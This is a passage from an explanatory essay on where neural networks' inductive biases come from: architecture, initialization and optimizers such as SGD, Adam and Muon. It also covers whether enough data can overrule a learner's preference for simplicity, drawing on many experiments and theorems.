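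The networks had ten layers of 40 units and learned functions of seven yes/no inputs from 64 of the 128 cases. For each target function, the researchers trained 1,000 networks from different random weights until they fitted all 64 cases, then tested them on the other 64. SGD did not make up for the weaker prior of the networks with σ_w = 8, which made far more errors on simple targets than networks with σ_w = 1. On very complex targets both did badly, and the gap between them shrank. The networks with σ_w = 1 most often learned a function simpler than the target, while those with σ_w = 8 typically learned a more complex one.

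The effect is surprisingly large, given that the prior at σ_w = 8 still makes the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each one has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), their combined probability is proportional to 2^((1−α)K). With α = 1, every level of complexity is about equally likely, and the networks with σ_w = 1 were close to this case. With α = 0.9, functions of complexity 100 are together 2^5 = 32 times as likely as functions of complexity 50, and with α = 0.5 they are about 34 million times as likely.

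The researchers also used this account to predict what SGD learns. They multiplied the prior probability of each level of complexity by an estimate of how well functions at that level could fit the data. The predictions matched the main trends in what SGD learned, for both values of σ_w, several targets and several training set sizes.

They found the same pattern in larger tanh networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories. Test error rose with σ_w and with depth. They could not calculate the full posterior for these networks, so their only evidence is that the results look similar to those from the smaller networks.

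This is stronger evidence than the correlation, but varying σ_w doesn't isolate the effect of the function prior, because σ_w also sets the point from which SGD starts. A network with large initial weights might generalize badly because SGD can't get far from a bad start. Mingard and colleagues allow that SGD may add useful biases, and they think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimizer induces.

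### How training erases the initialization scale

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (May 2026) tests how much the starting scale, σ_w, still matters after different kinds of training. The study varied σ_w from 0.1 to 2.5 and, at each setting, trained ten ResNets, a family of image networks with residual connections, on CIFAR-10. It defines "initialization memory" as the gap in mean test accuracy between the best and worst values of σ_w.

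Plain SGD with a low learning rate left a large gap. At a batch size of 128, accuracy on the training images was above 99.5% for every σ_w, but test accuracy ran from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Extending the training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data made almost no difference. Other procedures reduced the gap or removed it:

| Training procedure | Gap at batch size 16 (points) | Gap at batch size 128 (points) |
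|---|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 22.8 | 26.5 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, strong weight penalty | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| Standard tuned SGD recipe | not reported | 0.0 |

At a batch size of 128, the gap was 4.7 points for AdamW (a version of Adam that shrinks the weights slightly at each step) and 4.0 for Muon. The tuned recipe used a learning rate of 0.1, momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next), a weight penalty and randomly altered copies of the images. It gave the highest accuracy in the study, 94.2%.

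A network with only two weights, u and v, shows why the procedures differ. Its output for an input x is uvx, and many pairs of weights give the same product and so compute the same function. The quantity D = u² − v² records which pair the network has. Let η be the learning rate and g the slope of the loss with respect to the product uv. One step of gradient descent changes u by −ηgv and v by −ηgu. Squaring and subtracting, the terms in η cancel, leaving

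new D = D × (1 − η²g²)

With η = 0.001, η² is one millionth, so the network can fit its data perfectly while D stays close to its random initial value. A weight penalty of strength λ shrinks u and v directly, which reduces D by a fraction of about 2ηλ at each step. Adam rescales the steps for u and v separately, so the terms in η no longer cancel, and D can change at a rate proportional to η rather than η².

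From such arguments the study derives three "forgetting timescales", each a running total over all the steps of training. Here B is the batch size:

- For plain SGD, the total is the sum of η² divided by B. Smaller batches give noisier slopes, so D changes faster.
- For a weight penalty, it is λ times the sum of η.
- For Adam and similar optimizers, it is the sum of η.

The starting scale should stop mattering once the relevant total is well above 1. For SGD with a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 128, the total is about 0.0007 after 300 passes and 0.012 after 5,000, which explains why the extra training had no effect. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 16, the total reaches 4.7 and the gap falls to 9.7 points. With the same learning rate and a batch size of 128, a weight penalty that brings the total to 0.94 leaves a gap of 17.4 points, while a penalty five times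 as strong leaves a gap of less than 1 point. The same calculation gives Adam a total of about 94 at a batch size of 128.

The formulas are exact only for simple linear networks, and the experiments covered only ResNets on one image dataset. The study also varied only the overall scale of the starting weights, and it cites evidence that the particular random draw of those weights can leave traces in language models.

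They conclude that the Occam's razor that matters in practice comes from regularizers that act during training, meaning anything that pulls the weights towards particular solutions, rather than from the parameter-function map. Their experiments don't establish this. Every run in a comparison used the same architecture, so we would expect a gap of zero if training erased the effect of the starting scale but kept the architecture's biases. Showing that training also erased those biases would require different architectures to end at the same functions. Teney and colleagues found that changing the activation function changed what trained networks learned.

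The large gap under plain SGD is harder to reconcile with the view that P(f) decides the outcome. These ResNets use batch normalization, which largely removes the effect of weight size on the function, so σ_w should barely have affected the function prior, unlike in the tanh networks. σ_w probably affected mainly the training, since a step of a given size changes a large weight proportionally less. If so, networks with nearly the same prior reached test accuracies almost 27 points apart, which is too much to call a second-order effect.

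Mingard and colleagues trained the networks in their image experiments using SGD with a learning rate of 0.001 and stopped as soon as the network fitted the training set. Such training preserves the starting scale, so a tuned recipe might have reduced the effect of σ_w there too. The initialization scale is therefore a poor candidate for a fixed prior under retraining, because common training recipes largely erase it within a single run.

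### Training without noise

The batches in SGD are random samples, so each step is noisy. Many researchers thought this noise steered networks towards solutions that generalize. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested the idea in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* by training a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in every step.

Switching from SGD to full batches with no other changes lowered accuracy from 95.70% to 75.42%. Making ten times as many passes through the data with a gentler learning-rate schedule raised it to 87.36%, and also limiting the size of each step raised it to 93.85%. Then adding a penalty to the loss and doubling the learning rate brought it to 95.68%, level with SGD.

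Up to this point, the training still altered the images at random. To remove that source of noise, Geiping and colleagues prepared ten altered copies of each image in advance and kept them fixed. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same enlarged set.

So the noise isn't necessary, at least for image networks of this kind, but the optimizer may still contribute. Theoretical work had shown that SGD with fairly large steps behaves as if the loss included a penalty on steep slopes within each batch. Geiping and colleagues added a copy of this penalty, replacing an implicit bias of SGD with an explicit one. Every version of their training also used some form of gradient descent, which has biases even without noise.

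### Guessing the weights

The most direct test uses no gradients. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues actually ran the guess-and-check procedure, drawing random weights until a network classified every training example correctly. This is feasible only with very few examples, because a classifier that guesses at random gets all 16 yes/no labels right once in 65,536 tries on average, and each further example doubles that number. In these small tests, the guessed networks were about as accurate on new examples as networks trained with SGD. Chiang and colleagues concluded that generalization does not depend strongly on the choice of optimizer.

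Teney and colleagues attribute the result to the architecture. They report that the result still holds with a different loss function but disappears when they replace the network with one designed to have no bias towards simplicity. They argue that guessing works because nearly every random network of the usual design computes a simple function, and simple functions that fit the data tend to generalize.

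Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison and found that Chiang and colleagues had put SGD at a disadvantage by drawing every starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights that large produce large outputs, so the loss is close to zero as soon as the network classifies the training examples correctly, and SGD stalls while those examples are still close to the decision boundary. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 small convolutional networks to tell the digit 0 from the digit 7 using 16 images. With the original starting weights, mean test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guessing. With a standard initialization rule, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%. The accuracy of guessing stayed about the same because rescaling the weights of these networks does not change how they classify.

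On this task, the architecture reduced the error from the 50% expected by chance to about 17%, and SGD with well-chosen starting weights reduced it further to about 4%. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the data, it improved almost all of them. The optimizer's contribution is much easier to change than the architecture's. A different rule for the starting weights changed the error by nearly 13 points with the same network and data.

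They also varied the width and depth of the networks. Increasing width improved performance under SGD but made little difference under guessing, so they attribute the benefit of width to the optimizer. Increasing depth hurt performance under guessing and didn't improve it under SGD, which they attribute to the architecture. They limit this conclusion about depth to very small training sets, since deep networks are known to do well with plentiful data.

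SGD clearly beat random sampling here but slightly lost to it in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. The experiments differ in the amount of data, 16 images here against 10,000 there, and may also differ in what counts as a fit. Guess-and-check accepts any network whose outputs fall on the right side of the boundary, however narrowly. The main Gaussian process calculation required outputs close to +1 or −1, which excludes narrow fits. Peleg and Hein found that SGD's advantage came with a wider margin around the boundary, so the Gaussian process may already have included part of what they attribute to SGD.

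Theory has not settled the matter either. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified model called matrix factorization. The learner fills in a table of numbers from a few measurements by writing it as a product of several other tables. The true table has a simple structure that a good learner should find. For some activation functions, including tanh, they proved that guess-and-check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the data. Roughly, the entries of a very wide random product behave like independent random numbers, so knowing some of them doesn't help predict the rest. Gradient descent is known to do well on this problem.

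Alexander and colleagues proved that, for networks with no activation function, guess-and-check improves with depth until it is perfect. Peleg and Hein saw the opposite in image networks. The theorem on width also does not cover ReLU, so neither theorem applies directly to the networks Peleg and Hein tested.

A result for ReLU networks came in October 2026. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, considered a large network of width W and depth D whose weights come at random from all the settings that fit n training examples. They assume that a smaller network, of width w and depth d, could explain the data. They proved that the large network's error on new examples is then at most about

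w × d × W × D / n

apart from constants and logarithms. With W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, the top line is 300,000, although the large network has about ten million weights. The number of examples needed thus depends partly on the size of the simplest explanation.

This works because a large network can imitate a small one in an enormous number of ways, for example by varying the weights of units that have no effect on the output. Together these settings take up far more of the weight space than the settings that fit the training data but fail elsewhere. Madhow and Wang extend the proof to data with some wrong labels, but the guarantee becomes weak. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error rate is roughly W × ε, where W is the network's width. For a network 1,000 units wide with 1% wrong labels, the bound is 10, which is uninformative because an error rate can't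 exceed 1. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the errors of random sampling, so it is consistent with the large improvement that Peleg and Hein got from SGD.

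## What preferences does the optimizer add?

Gradient descent is more likely to reach some of the weight settings that fit the data than others. It follows a path from the starting weights, and where it ends depends on the rule for taking steps. Two optimizers can therefore start from the same weights, fit the same examples perfectly and learn different functions. Researchers have proved which solution each rule reaches for the simplest models, but the evidence for larger networks comes mostly from experiments on small tasks.

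### The maximum-margin solution

The clearest case is a linear classifier, which assigns inputs to one of two classes by the sign of their weighted sum. If one straight boundary separates the two classes, infinitely many others usually do too. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent with small enough steps tends towards the maximum-margin boundary from any starting weights. This boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example, even though the loss contains no term for that distance.

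The proof covers losses, including the logistic loss, that shrink roughly exponentially as an output moves further to the correct side. Such a loss never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights even after it has classified every example correctly. Suppose two examples of similar size have outputs of 5 and 10. Their contributions to the gradient are proportional to e^-5 and e^-10, so the example nearer the boundary contributes about 150 times as much. Once the weights have doubled, the outputs are 10 and 20 and the ratio is about 22,000. Eventually only the nearest examples affect the direction of the weights, and the boundary ends up as far from them as possible.

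In symbols, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the maximum-margin solution and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. The first term grows without limit, so it eventually swamps the remainder, and the influence of the starting weights along with it. But this is very slow. The gap between the current direction and the maximum-margin direction shrinks like 1/log t, so halving the gap that remains after a thousand steps takes until about step one million. The preference thus continues to act long after the model fits the data. Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without regularization. Its error on held-out images fell from 11.1% to 8.9% between the 200th and 4,000th passes, although its training error was already down to 0.6% at the start of that period.

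Different optimizers add different preferences. Suppose there are only two training examples, (3, 1) labelled yes and (−3, −1) labelled no, and both weights of a linear classifier start at zero. The gradient always points along (3, 1), so gradient descent makes the first weight three times as large as the second. Sign descent uses only the sign of each weight's slope and moves every weight by the same amount, so it makes the two weights equal. Both classifiers get both examples right, but they give opposite answers for the new input (1, −2), where weights of 3 and 1 give a total of 1 and weights of 1 and 1 give a total of −1.

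Adam without its running averages is sign descent. Soudry and colleagues ran Adam for two million passes over a small dataset, and it did not reach the maximum-margin boundary that gradient descent approaches. Gradient descent with momentum still approached that boundary.

The choice of loss also matters, since later work found that slower-decaying losses do not lead to the maximum margin. The theorem extends to deep networks only in restricted cases, such as training a single layer once the ReLU units have stopped switching on and off. Still, it fits Peleg and Hein's observation that SGD's advantage over guessing came with a wider margin.

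### Strong components first

A second preference concerns the order of learning. The simplest network that shows it has two layers and no activation function, so its output is VUx, where x is the input and U and V are the layers' weight matrices. Like any matrix, the product VU is a sum of components, each of which turns one input pattern into one output pattern. A component's strength is its singular value, s. Suppose fitting the data requires two components, with s = 4 and s = 1, and the network has to learn both from tiny starting weights.

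Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, set out the mathematics for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They assume that the input numbers are uncorrelated with equal variance, and that the starting weights line up with the components. Each component then develops independently, like a network with only two weights, u and v, whose product σ has to grow to s:

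du/dt = v(s − uv) and dv/dt = u(s − uv)

If u and v start out equal, they stay equal, and σ = uv obeys

dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ)

While σ is tiny, it grows exponentially at the rate 2s, so the time it takes to become noticeable is proportional to 1/s, up to a logarithmic factor. If σ starts at one millionth, the strong component reaches half its final strength at t = 1.9 and the weak one at t = 6.9. The ratio of these times approaches four as the starting value gets smaller.

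Muon works differently. It takes the update for a whole weight matrix, keeps the component directions, and sets all their strengths to approximately the same value. Spectral descent is an idealized form of Muon that does this exactly and has no momentum. Under this rule, u and v both grow at a constant speed until their product reaches s, which gives

σ(t) = min(t², s)

The two components now grow at the same speed, and the weak one finishes first, because the time to finish is proportional to √s:

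| | Time | Component with s = 4 | Component with s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 2.5 | 3.97 | 0.0001 |
| Gradient flow | 10 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Spectral descent | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Spectral descent | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spectral descent | 2 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

(The time units of the two rules are not comparable.)

Both rules end at the same matrix here, because only one matrix minimizes the loss. The order of learning affects the outcome if training stops early, or if several solutions fit and learning one removes the error that would have driven the network towards the others. The strength s also comes from the data. Gradient flow first learns the input pattern most strongly related to the output, even if no short program could describe that pattern.

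Dragutinović and colleagues proved a similar contrast for a simplified form of attention, in which units called heads work in parallel. Gradient flow trains the heads one after another, while spectral descent trains them all together.

### SGD and simple features

Experiments on non-linear networks had already found that SGD learns simple functions first. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) measured how much of a network's early performance a linear classifier could explain. They used mutual information, which here is how much the network's predictions reveal about the true labels, and calculated how much of it disappears once the linear classifier's predictions are known.

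In one task, a convolutional network learned to tell the first five categories of CIFAR-10 from the last five. When it first performed as well as the best linear classifier, a linear classifier accounted for 80% of its success, while a random classifier with the same accuracy as the linear one accounted for only 31%. The linear classifier was selected to match the network as closely as possible, which probably raises the 80% figure somewhat. As training went on, the network learned more complex distinctions but kept what it shared with the linear classifier, even after it fitted every training example.

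*On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman et al., 2018) reports a related order, in which networks learn the slowly varying, low-frequency parts of a function before the high-frequency parts. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang et al., 2019) explains this using the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output for another. The kernel splits the network's error into separate patterns, each shrinking at its own rate. If one rate is ten times another and both errors decay exponentially, the slower error is still at 63% of its original size when the faster one is down to 1%. Cao and colleagues proved that, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, very wide networks learn the smoother patterns more easily.

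The kernel depends on the architecture and the starting weights, and it determines the order in which gradient descent learns the components of the target function. Spectral bias therefore depends on both the kernel and the optimizer, and an optimizer that rescales its steps could change the order even with the same architecture.

Learning simple features first can do harm because a network may never learn the others, as Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to predict the label as well as that feature allows. In one of their datasets, each example has 50 coordinates, any one of which is enough to predict the label perfectly. The first coordinate needs only one straight cut, while each of the other 49 has five alternating bands of yes and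 no labels and needs four cuts.

To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled some of them across examples and measured how well the outputs still separated the two classes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The score fell to 0.5 when they shuffled the simple feature but stayed at 1.0 when they shuffled all 49 complex ones, so the network had not used the complex features, though they were also good predictors. Networks trained on images of a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck likewise used only the digit.

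In another version, Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple feature, so that a straight cut on it could classify at most 95% of examples correctly, while the complex features still allowed 100%. The networks still relied only on the simple feature. Neither combining several networks nor adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered examples, solved the problem. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) rigorously defines this bias for networks with one hidden layer. The bias can also do harm when there is no obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports worse results for groups whose examples are more complex for the model, even when the data are balanced.

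These datasets were built to contain one very easy feature, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the result holds more widely. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) also found, in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, that more data can move a network from a simple feature to a complex one that predicts better.

### Adam compared with SGD

Most of this work used SGD, while developers of language models usually use other optimizers. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared SGD with Adam. They analyzed a two-layer ReLU network that classifies points in a plane. One class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one high and one low. The best boundary is bent. They proved that gradient flow produces a vertical line, which uses only the horizontal coordinate, whereas sign descent produces a bent boundary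 that uses both coordinates.

Gradient flow turns every unit towards the horizontal coordinate because that coordinate has the larger slope on average. Sign descent ignores slope size, so a weak signal in the vertical coordinate moves the weights as far as a strong signal in the horizontal one. The theorems make no assumption about the direction of the starting weights, so the difference comes from the update rule. The difference had little effect on ordinary accuracy, however. With 5,000 training points, Adam's test accuracy was 0.32 percentage points higher.

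The gaps were much larger when the test data broke a shortcut present in the training data:

| Task | Measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits with a coloured patch that matches the class | Accuracy after swapping the patch colours | 66.6% | 86% |
| The same | Agreement with a linear model | 95.5% | 84% |
| Digit above a photograph, with the digit matching the class in 95% of images | Accuracy on the worst group of images | 0.81% | 14.17% |
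| The same | The same, after retraining the last layer on balanced data | 71.04% | 84.66% |
| Yes/no inputs with one simple and one complex feature | Test accuracy | 89.58% | 97.87% |

The photograph task resembles the one Shah and colleagues used, except that the digit no longer predicts the class perfectly. The worst group consists of images in which the digit and the photograph indicate different classes. Networks trained with SGD classified almost all of these images by the digit, while those trained with Adam did so for about 86%. Changing the optimizer thus weakened the preference for the simple feature without removing it. Retraining only the last layer raised accuracy to 71% or more with either optimizer, which shows that the networks had also learned a good deal about the photographs.

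Vasudeva and colleagues note that SGD may be the better choice when new data resemble the training data, because a bias towards simple features can help there. They do not conclude that Adam is better overall.

### Experiments with Muon

Dragutinović and colleagues tested whether losing the order of learning is harmful. They first trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, adding to each image one bright pixel whose position also indicated the digit. On test images where the pixel indicated a different digit from the handwriting, the network trained with SGD followed the handwriting more often, while the one trained with Muon followed the pixel more often. Training with SGD for 100 passes instead of 10 did not reverse its preference for the handwriting. Adam could also do worse than SGD here, though the results of Vasudeva and colleagues might suggest otherwise.

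With a dim pixel, SGD did better than Muon on images without the pixel, but with a bright pixel Muon did better. This fits the linear theory, in which gradient descent first learns the strongest feature in the data. That helps if the strongest feature is the one the developer wants, and hurts if it is a shortcut.

Another experiment used a linear network with seven input sources and seven output channels, joined by a shared middle layer. Each source had its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the network had to turn each number into a fixed pattern on whichever channel was selected. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and channel. One network was trained with SGD and another with spectral descent, and both learned those 14 perfectly. The SGD network also gave the right patterns for the other 35, and its middle layer had about four strong components, one for each number.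 The spectral descent network failed on most unseen combinations, and its middle layer had many more components.

Every training example strengthens a solution shared by all the combinations, so under gradient descent it grows faster than separate solutions for each combination. Spectral descent removes this advantage by making the solutions grow at the same speed.

In the last test, a two-layer transformer had to continue sequences that count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of a fixed size. The training sequences included steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and the test sequences had steps of −2, as in 8, 6, 4, 2, 8. The transformer trained with SGD predicted the test sequences nearly as well as sequences with steps of 2, but those trained with Muon, Adam and AdamW predicted them poorly. Introducing the step sizes gradually did not improve the results with Muon.

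However, SGD's success disappeared when the researchers replaced the squared-error loss with cross-entropy (the usual loss for language models), added layer normalization, added the non-linear layers that transformers normally have between attention layers, or made the heads smaller. Language models have the first three of these features, so the experiment doesn't show that language models would generalize better with SGD. Dragutinović and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how to train at large scale with SGD, because it is too unstable. They cite more direct evidence about language models from a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that GPT-2 models trained and fine-tuned with Muon memorized more than those trained with Adam or SGD.

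### Architecture, optimizer or the whole recipe

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers should choose optimizers partly for the solutions they produce, not only for speed. The architecture determines which functions a network can compute, but the optimizer affects which of those training can reach. For example, recurrent networks can in theory carry out any computation, but gradient descent may not be able to reach some of them because the path crosses regions where the gradient is almost zero.

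In one of their experiments, a small network learned three versions of the handwritten digits in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently. The researchers trained it with SGD, AdamW and Shampoo from the same starting weights. Shampoo resembles Adam but also accounts for how changing one weight affects the slope for another. The networks trained with Shampoo remembered the earlier versions best, and their internal signals occupied fewer dimensions. Since the architecture and data were also the same, the difference came from the optimizers and their settings, which the researchers had tuned separately for each optimizer.

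They also give an example in which the same bias could belong to either the architecture or the optimizer. A method called Powerpropagation replaces each weight θ with a power of another number φ, which makes small weights slow to change and so favours networks with many weights near zero. In the simplest case, with positive weights and θ = φ², the chain rule gives

dθ/dt = −4θ × (slope of the loss with respect to θ)

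This is ordinary gradient flow with every step multiplied by 4θ, so a weight of 0.01 moves a hundredth as fast as a weight of 1 with the same slope. When the steps are small, a developer could get the same result by leaving the network unchanged and putting the factor into the optimizer. Pascanu and colleagues suspect that many architectural choices have an equivalent in the learning rule, but they call this "duality" informal and have not proved it in general.

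Even if the architecture and the optimizer are interchangeable as sources of bias, there are two arguments for varying the optimizer rather than only the architecture. Some biases are easier to build into the optimizer, and developers who fine-tune a large pretrained model often can't change its architecture but can still choose the optimizer.

Premise 2 of the argument, that a network's preferences come from the learner, is therefore reasonable for the learner as a whole but not for the architecture alone. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* goes further and attributes the practical bias to the whole training recipe. The close match between SGD and random sampling on clean data suggests that the architecture is still mainly responsible for excluding bad functions. But a test on ordinary images can't distinguish a network that uses the digit from one that uses the vehicle, because their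 outputs differ only when the cues conflict.

This also weakens premise 3, that retraining leaves the preferences in place. A developer who retrains with Muon instead of Adam has changed part of the supposed prior, even if the architecture and data stay the same. Fine-tuning with a new optimizer also changes it, although the old optimizer's influence may persist in the starting weights.

Unlike Yudkowsky's agent, developers do not use the old prior to judge its replacement. Muon spread because it trains networks faster, and DeepSeek adopted it for V4 while researchers were still working out which solutions it favours. The optimizer's part of the bias can therefore change between models without anyone judging whether the new preference is better.

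## When does more data overrule the learner's bias?

Enough data can outweigh a learner's bias even if the bias doesn't change. A theorem in Bayesian statistics shows that people who start with different priors and see the same evidence usually come to make nearly the same predictions. If this carried over to neural networks, premise 3 would be true but matter little, because retraining would preserve a bias that no longer affected the result. But the theorem holds only for certain priors, and only for predictions about the kind of data the learner has seen.

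### How evidence outweighs a prior

Yudkowsky's agent gives 90% to one hypothesis and 10% to its rival. Suppose the rival is true, and each observation is twice as likely under the rival as under the first hypothesis. Each observation then doubles the odds on the rival, which start at 1 to 9. After seven observations they are 128 to 9, or about 93%. An agent that started with the two percentages reversed would now give the rival 99.9%. The two agents therefore make almost the same predictions, even though neither would have agreed to swap priors with the other.

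The general result follows from one inequality. A Bayesian learner predicts with a weighted average of its hypotheses, so the probability P that it gives to a body of data is a sum of terms, one for each hypothesis. The sum can't be smaller than any single term. If the true hypothesis h has prior weight w, then P(data) ≥ w × h(data), and taking logarithms gives

−log₂ P(data) ≤ −log₂ h(data) + log₂(1/w)

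The left side is the learner's total prediction loss in bits. Giving a probability of 1/2 to what actually happens adds one bit, and giving it 1/8 adds three. However much data arrives, the learner's total loss is at most log₂(1/w) bits more than that of someone who knew the truth from the start. That is 3.3 bits for a weight of 10% and about 20 bits for a weight of one in a million. Since this bound is fixed, the average extra loss per prediction shrinks towards zero. If two priors each give non-zero weight to the other's hypotheses, the bound applies to both whichever hypothesis is true, and their predictions converge.

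Universal priors, which come from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, give a hypothesis more weight the shorter the program that computes it. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, the length of a description depends on the language, so there is a different universal prior for each programming language. But a program written for one language will run in another if a translator comes first. If the translator takes c bits, the two priors satisfy

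P₁(data) ≥ 2^(−c) × P₂(data)

and choosing the wrong language costs at most c bits in total. With a translator of 10,000 bits and a trillion tokens of text, this averages a hundred-millionth of a bit per token.

The bound fails when w is zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a probability of zero stays zero. For a learner that can only draw straight boundaries, w is zero if the true boundary is curved.

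Even when w is above zero, the bound limits only the learner's total loss, not when it occurs. A learner could predict well for years and then incur all 20 bits of loss on its first unusual case, by giving a probability of one in a million to what happens. So a learner can converge on common cases and still make a serious error on rare ones, where Yudkowsky expected a bad prior to do harm.

### Perfect fits and double descent

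Evan Hubinger's *Inductive biases stick around* (2019) argues against applying this result to modern machine learning. It responds to a claim he had heard, that inductive bias will stop mattering as datasets and models both grow. If a small model and a large one both fit their training data perfectly, that fit can't explain why the large one does better on new examples. The improvement must come from which of the many perfect fits training produces, and that depends on the bias.

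His evidence was double descent, a pattern that can appear when researchers train larger and larger models on the same data. The error on new examples first falls, because larger models can capture more of the real pattern, and then rises, because they also start to fit the noise. It peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can just fit every training example. Beyond that size the error falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

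Fitting curves to points shows how this can happen. Exactly one polynomial of degree nine or less passes through ten given points, and if the points are noisy it usually swings wildly between them. A preference for smooth curves makes no difference at this threshold, because there is only one perfect fit. With degree 50 there are infinitely many perfect fits, some of them smooth, and a learner that prefers smooth curves can find a good one. Hubinger therefore thought the threshold was the only region where the bias hardly matters.

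Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which standard image networks fit completely random labels almost perfectly. The networks were therefore flexible enough to memorize the real labels too, yet those trained on real labels did well on new images, even without the usual regularization. This supports the idea that something other than fit determines which solution a network learns. Sterkenburg and colleagues say they know of no theorem linking the simplicity of an individual model to good predictions. Preferring the simplest perfect fit is an assumption about the problem, which may be right for ordinary images and wrong elsewhere.

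Two readers objected in the comments. One, samsamoa, pointed out that double descent appears only when training goes on far longer than necessary. It vanishes with early stopping, which ends training once performance on held-out data stops improving. Hubinger accepted this but still thought larger models had better biases.

Rohin Shah, summarizing the post for an AI alignment newsletter, wrote that giving a model of fixed size more data weakens the bias's influence. Using a larger model on the same data strengthens it, because the same amount of information has to pick out one function from more candidates. He also expected powerful AI systems to have far too few weights to fit all their data.

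Later work mostly supports samsamoa on double descent itself. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, report that researchers no longer expect the effect when training includes suitable regularization, such as early stopping. The effect is generally absent from studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, notes that it also occurs in linear models and random forests. But he reports that larger models past the threshold can be more compressible, which fits Hubinger's suggestion that they are simpler.

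Hubinger's argument doesn't depend on the peak in the curve, but it requires several functions to fit the data equally well. A language model's training data as a whole rarely allow this. OLMo2-7B trained on about 600 tokens for each of its weights, and it can't memorize them all. On most common questions the data probably outweigh the bias, as Rohin Shah suggested. But on questions the text hardly covers, many functions may still fit equally well, however large the dataset is.

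### The price of a complex rule

Marty and colleagues offer a way to calculate how much data it takes to overrule a preference for simplicity. They treat training as a compression problem. Someone who wants to send the labels of N examples to a colleague can first send a rule that predicts them, then send the corrections. Apart from a term that is the same for every rule, the expected cost in bits is

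total cost = L + N × D

where L is the length of the rule and D is the average number of extra bits per example that the rule needs because its predictions are imperfect. An ideal compressor picks the rule with the lowest total. When N is small, L dominates and the simple rule wins. As N grows, D matters more.

Suppose a simple rule costs 100 bits and a complex one costs 1,000, and the complex rule saves 0.1 bit per example. The extra 900 bits pay for themselves after 900 / 0.1 = 9,000 examples. If the complex rule predicts as well as possible, the totals are:

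| Examples | Simple rule (bits) | Complex rule (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20,000 | 2,100 | 1,000 |

If the saving were 0.01 bit per example, the learner would switch at 90,000 examples. If both rules give the same predictions on every training example, the saving is zero, and no amount of such data will make the learner switch.

Marty and colleagues tested the account on small networks that had to decide whether a handwritten digit was 5 or more. In one setting, the digit's shape always indicated the right label, while its colour did so in only 75% of images. The networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on shape when trained on more.

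In another setting, more data did harm. The shape predicted the correct label only 85% of the time, but each image also had one of 100 watermark patterns in its last column of pixels. The watermark showed which colour went with which label, so a network that had memorized all the patterns could get every label right. The networks used the shape when they had a moderate amount of data, but with a lot of data they switched to the watermarks, which would not help them on images with unfamiliar patterns.

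The researchers also varied how complex and how reliable the features were. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually, whereas under the theory the switch is abrupt. However, the predictions were not independent of the networks. To estimate L, the researchers trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative, and added up the excess errors the networks made before learning it. A rule is "simple" in this sense if this learner picks it up from few examples. L therefore includes the learner's bias, and a different architecture or optimizer could have different values of L and switch at different points.

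The account is also idealized. It implies that any positive saving will eventually cause a switch, but the networks Shah and colleagues trained kept using a simple feature that gave 95% accuracy, even though other features allowed 100%.
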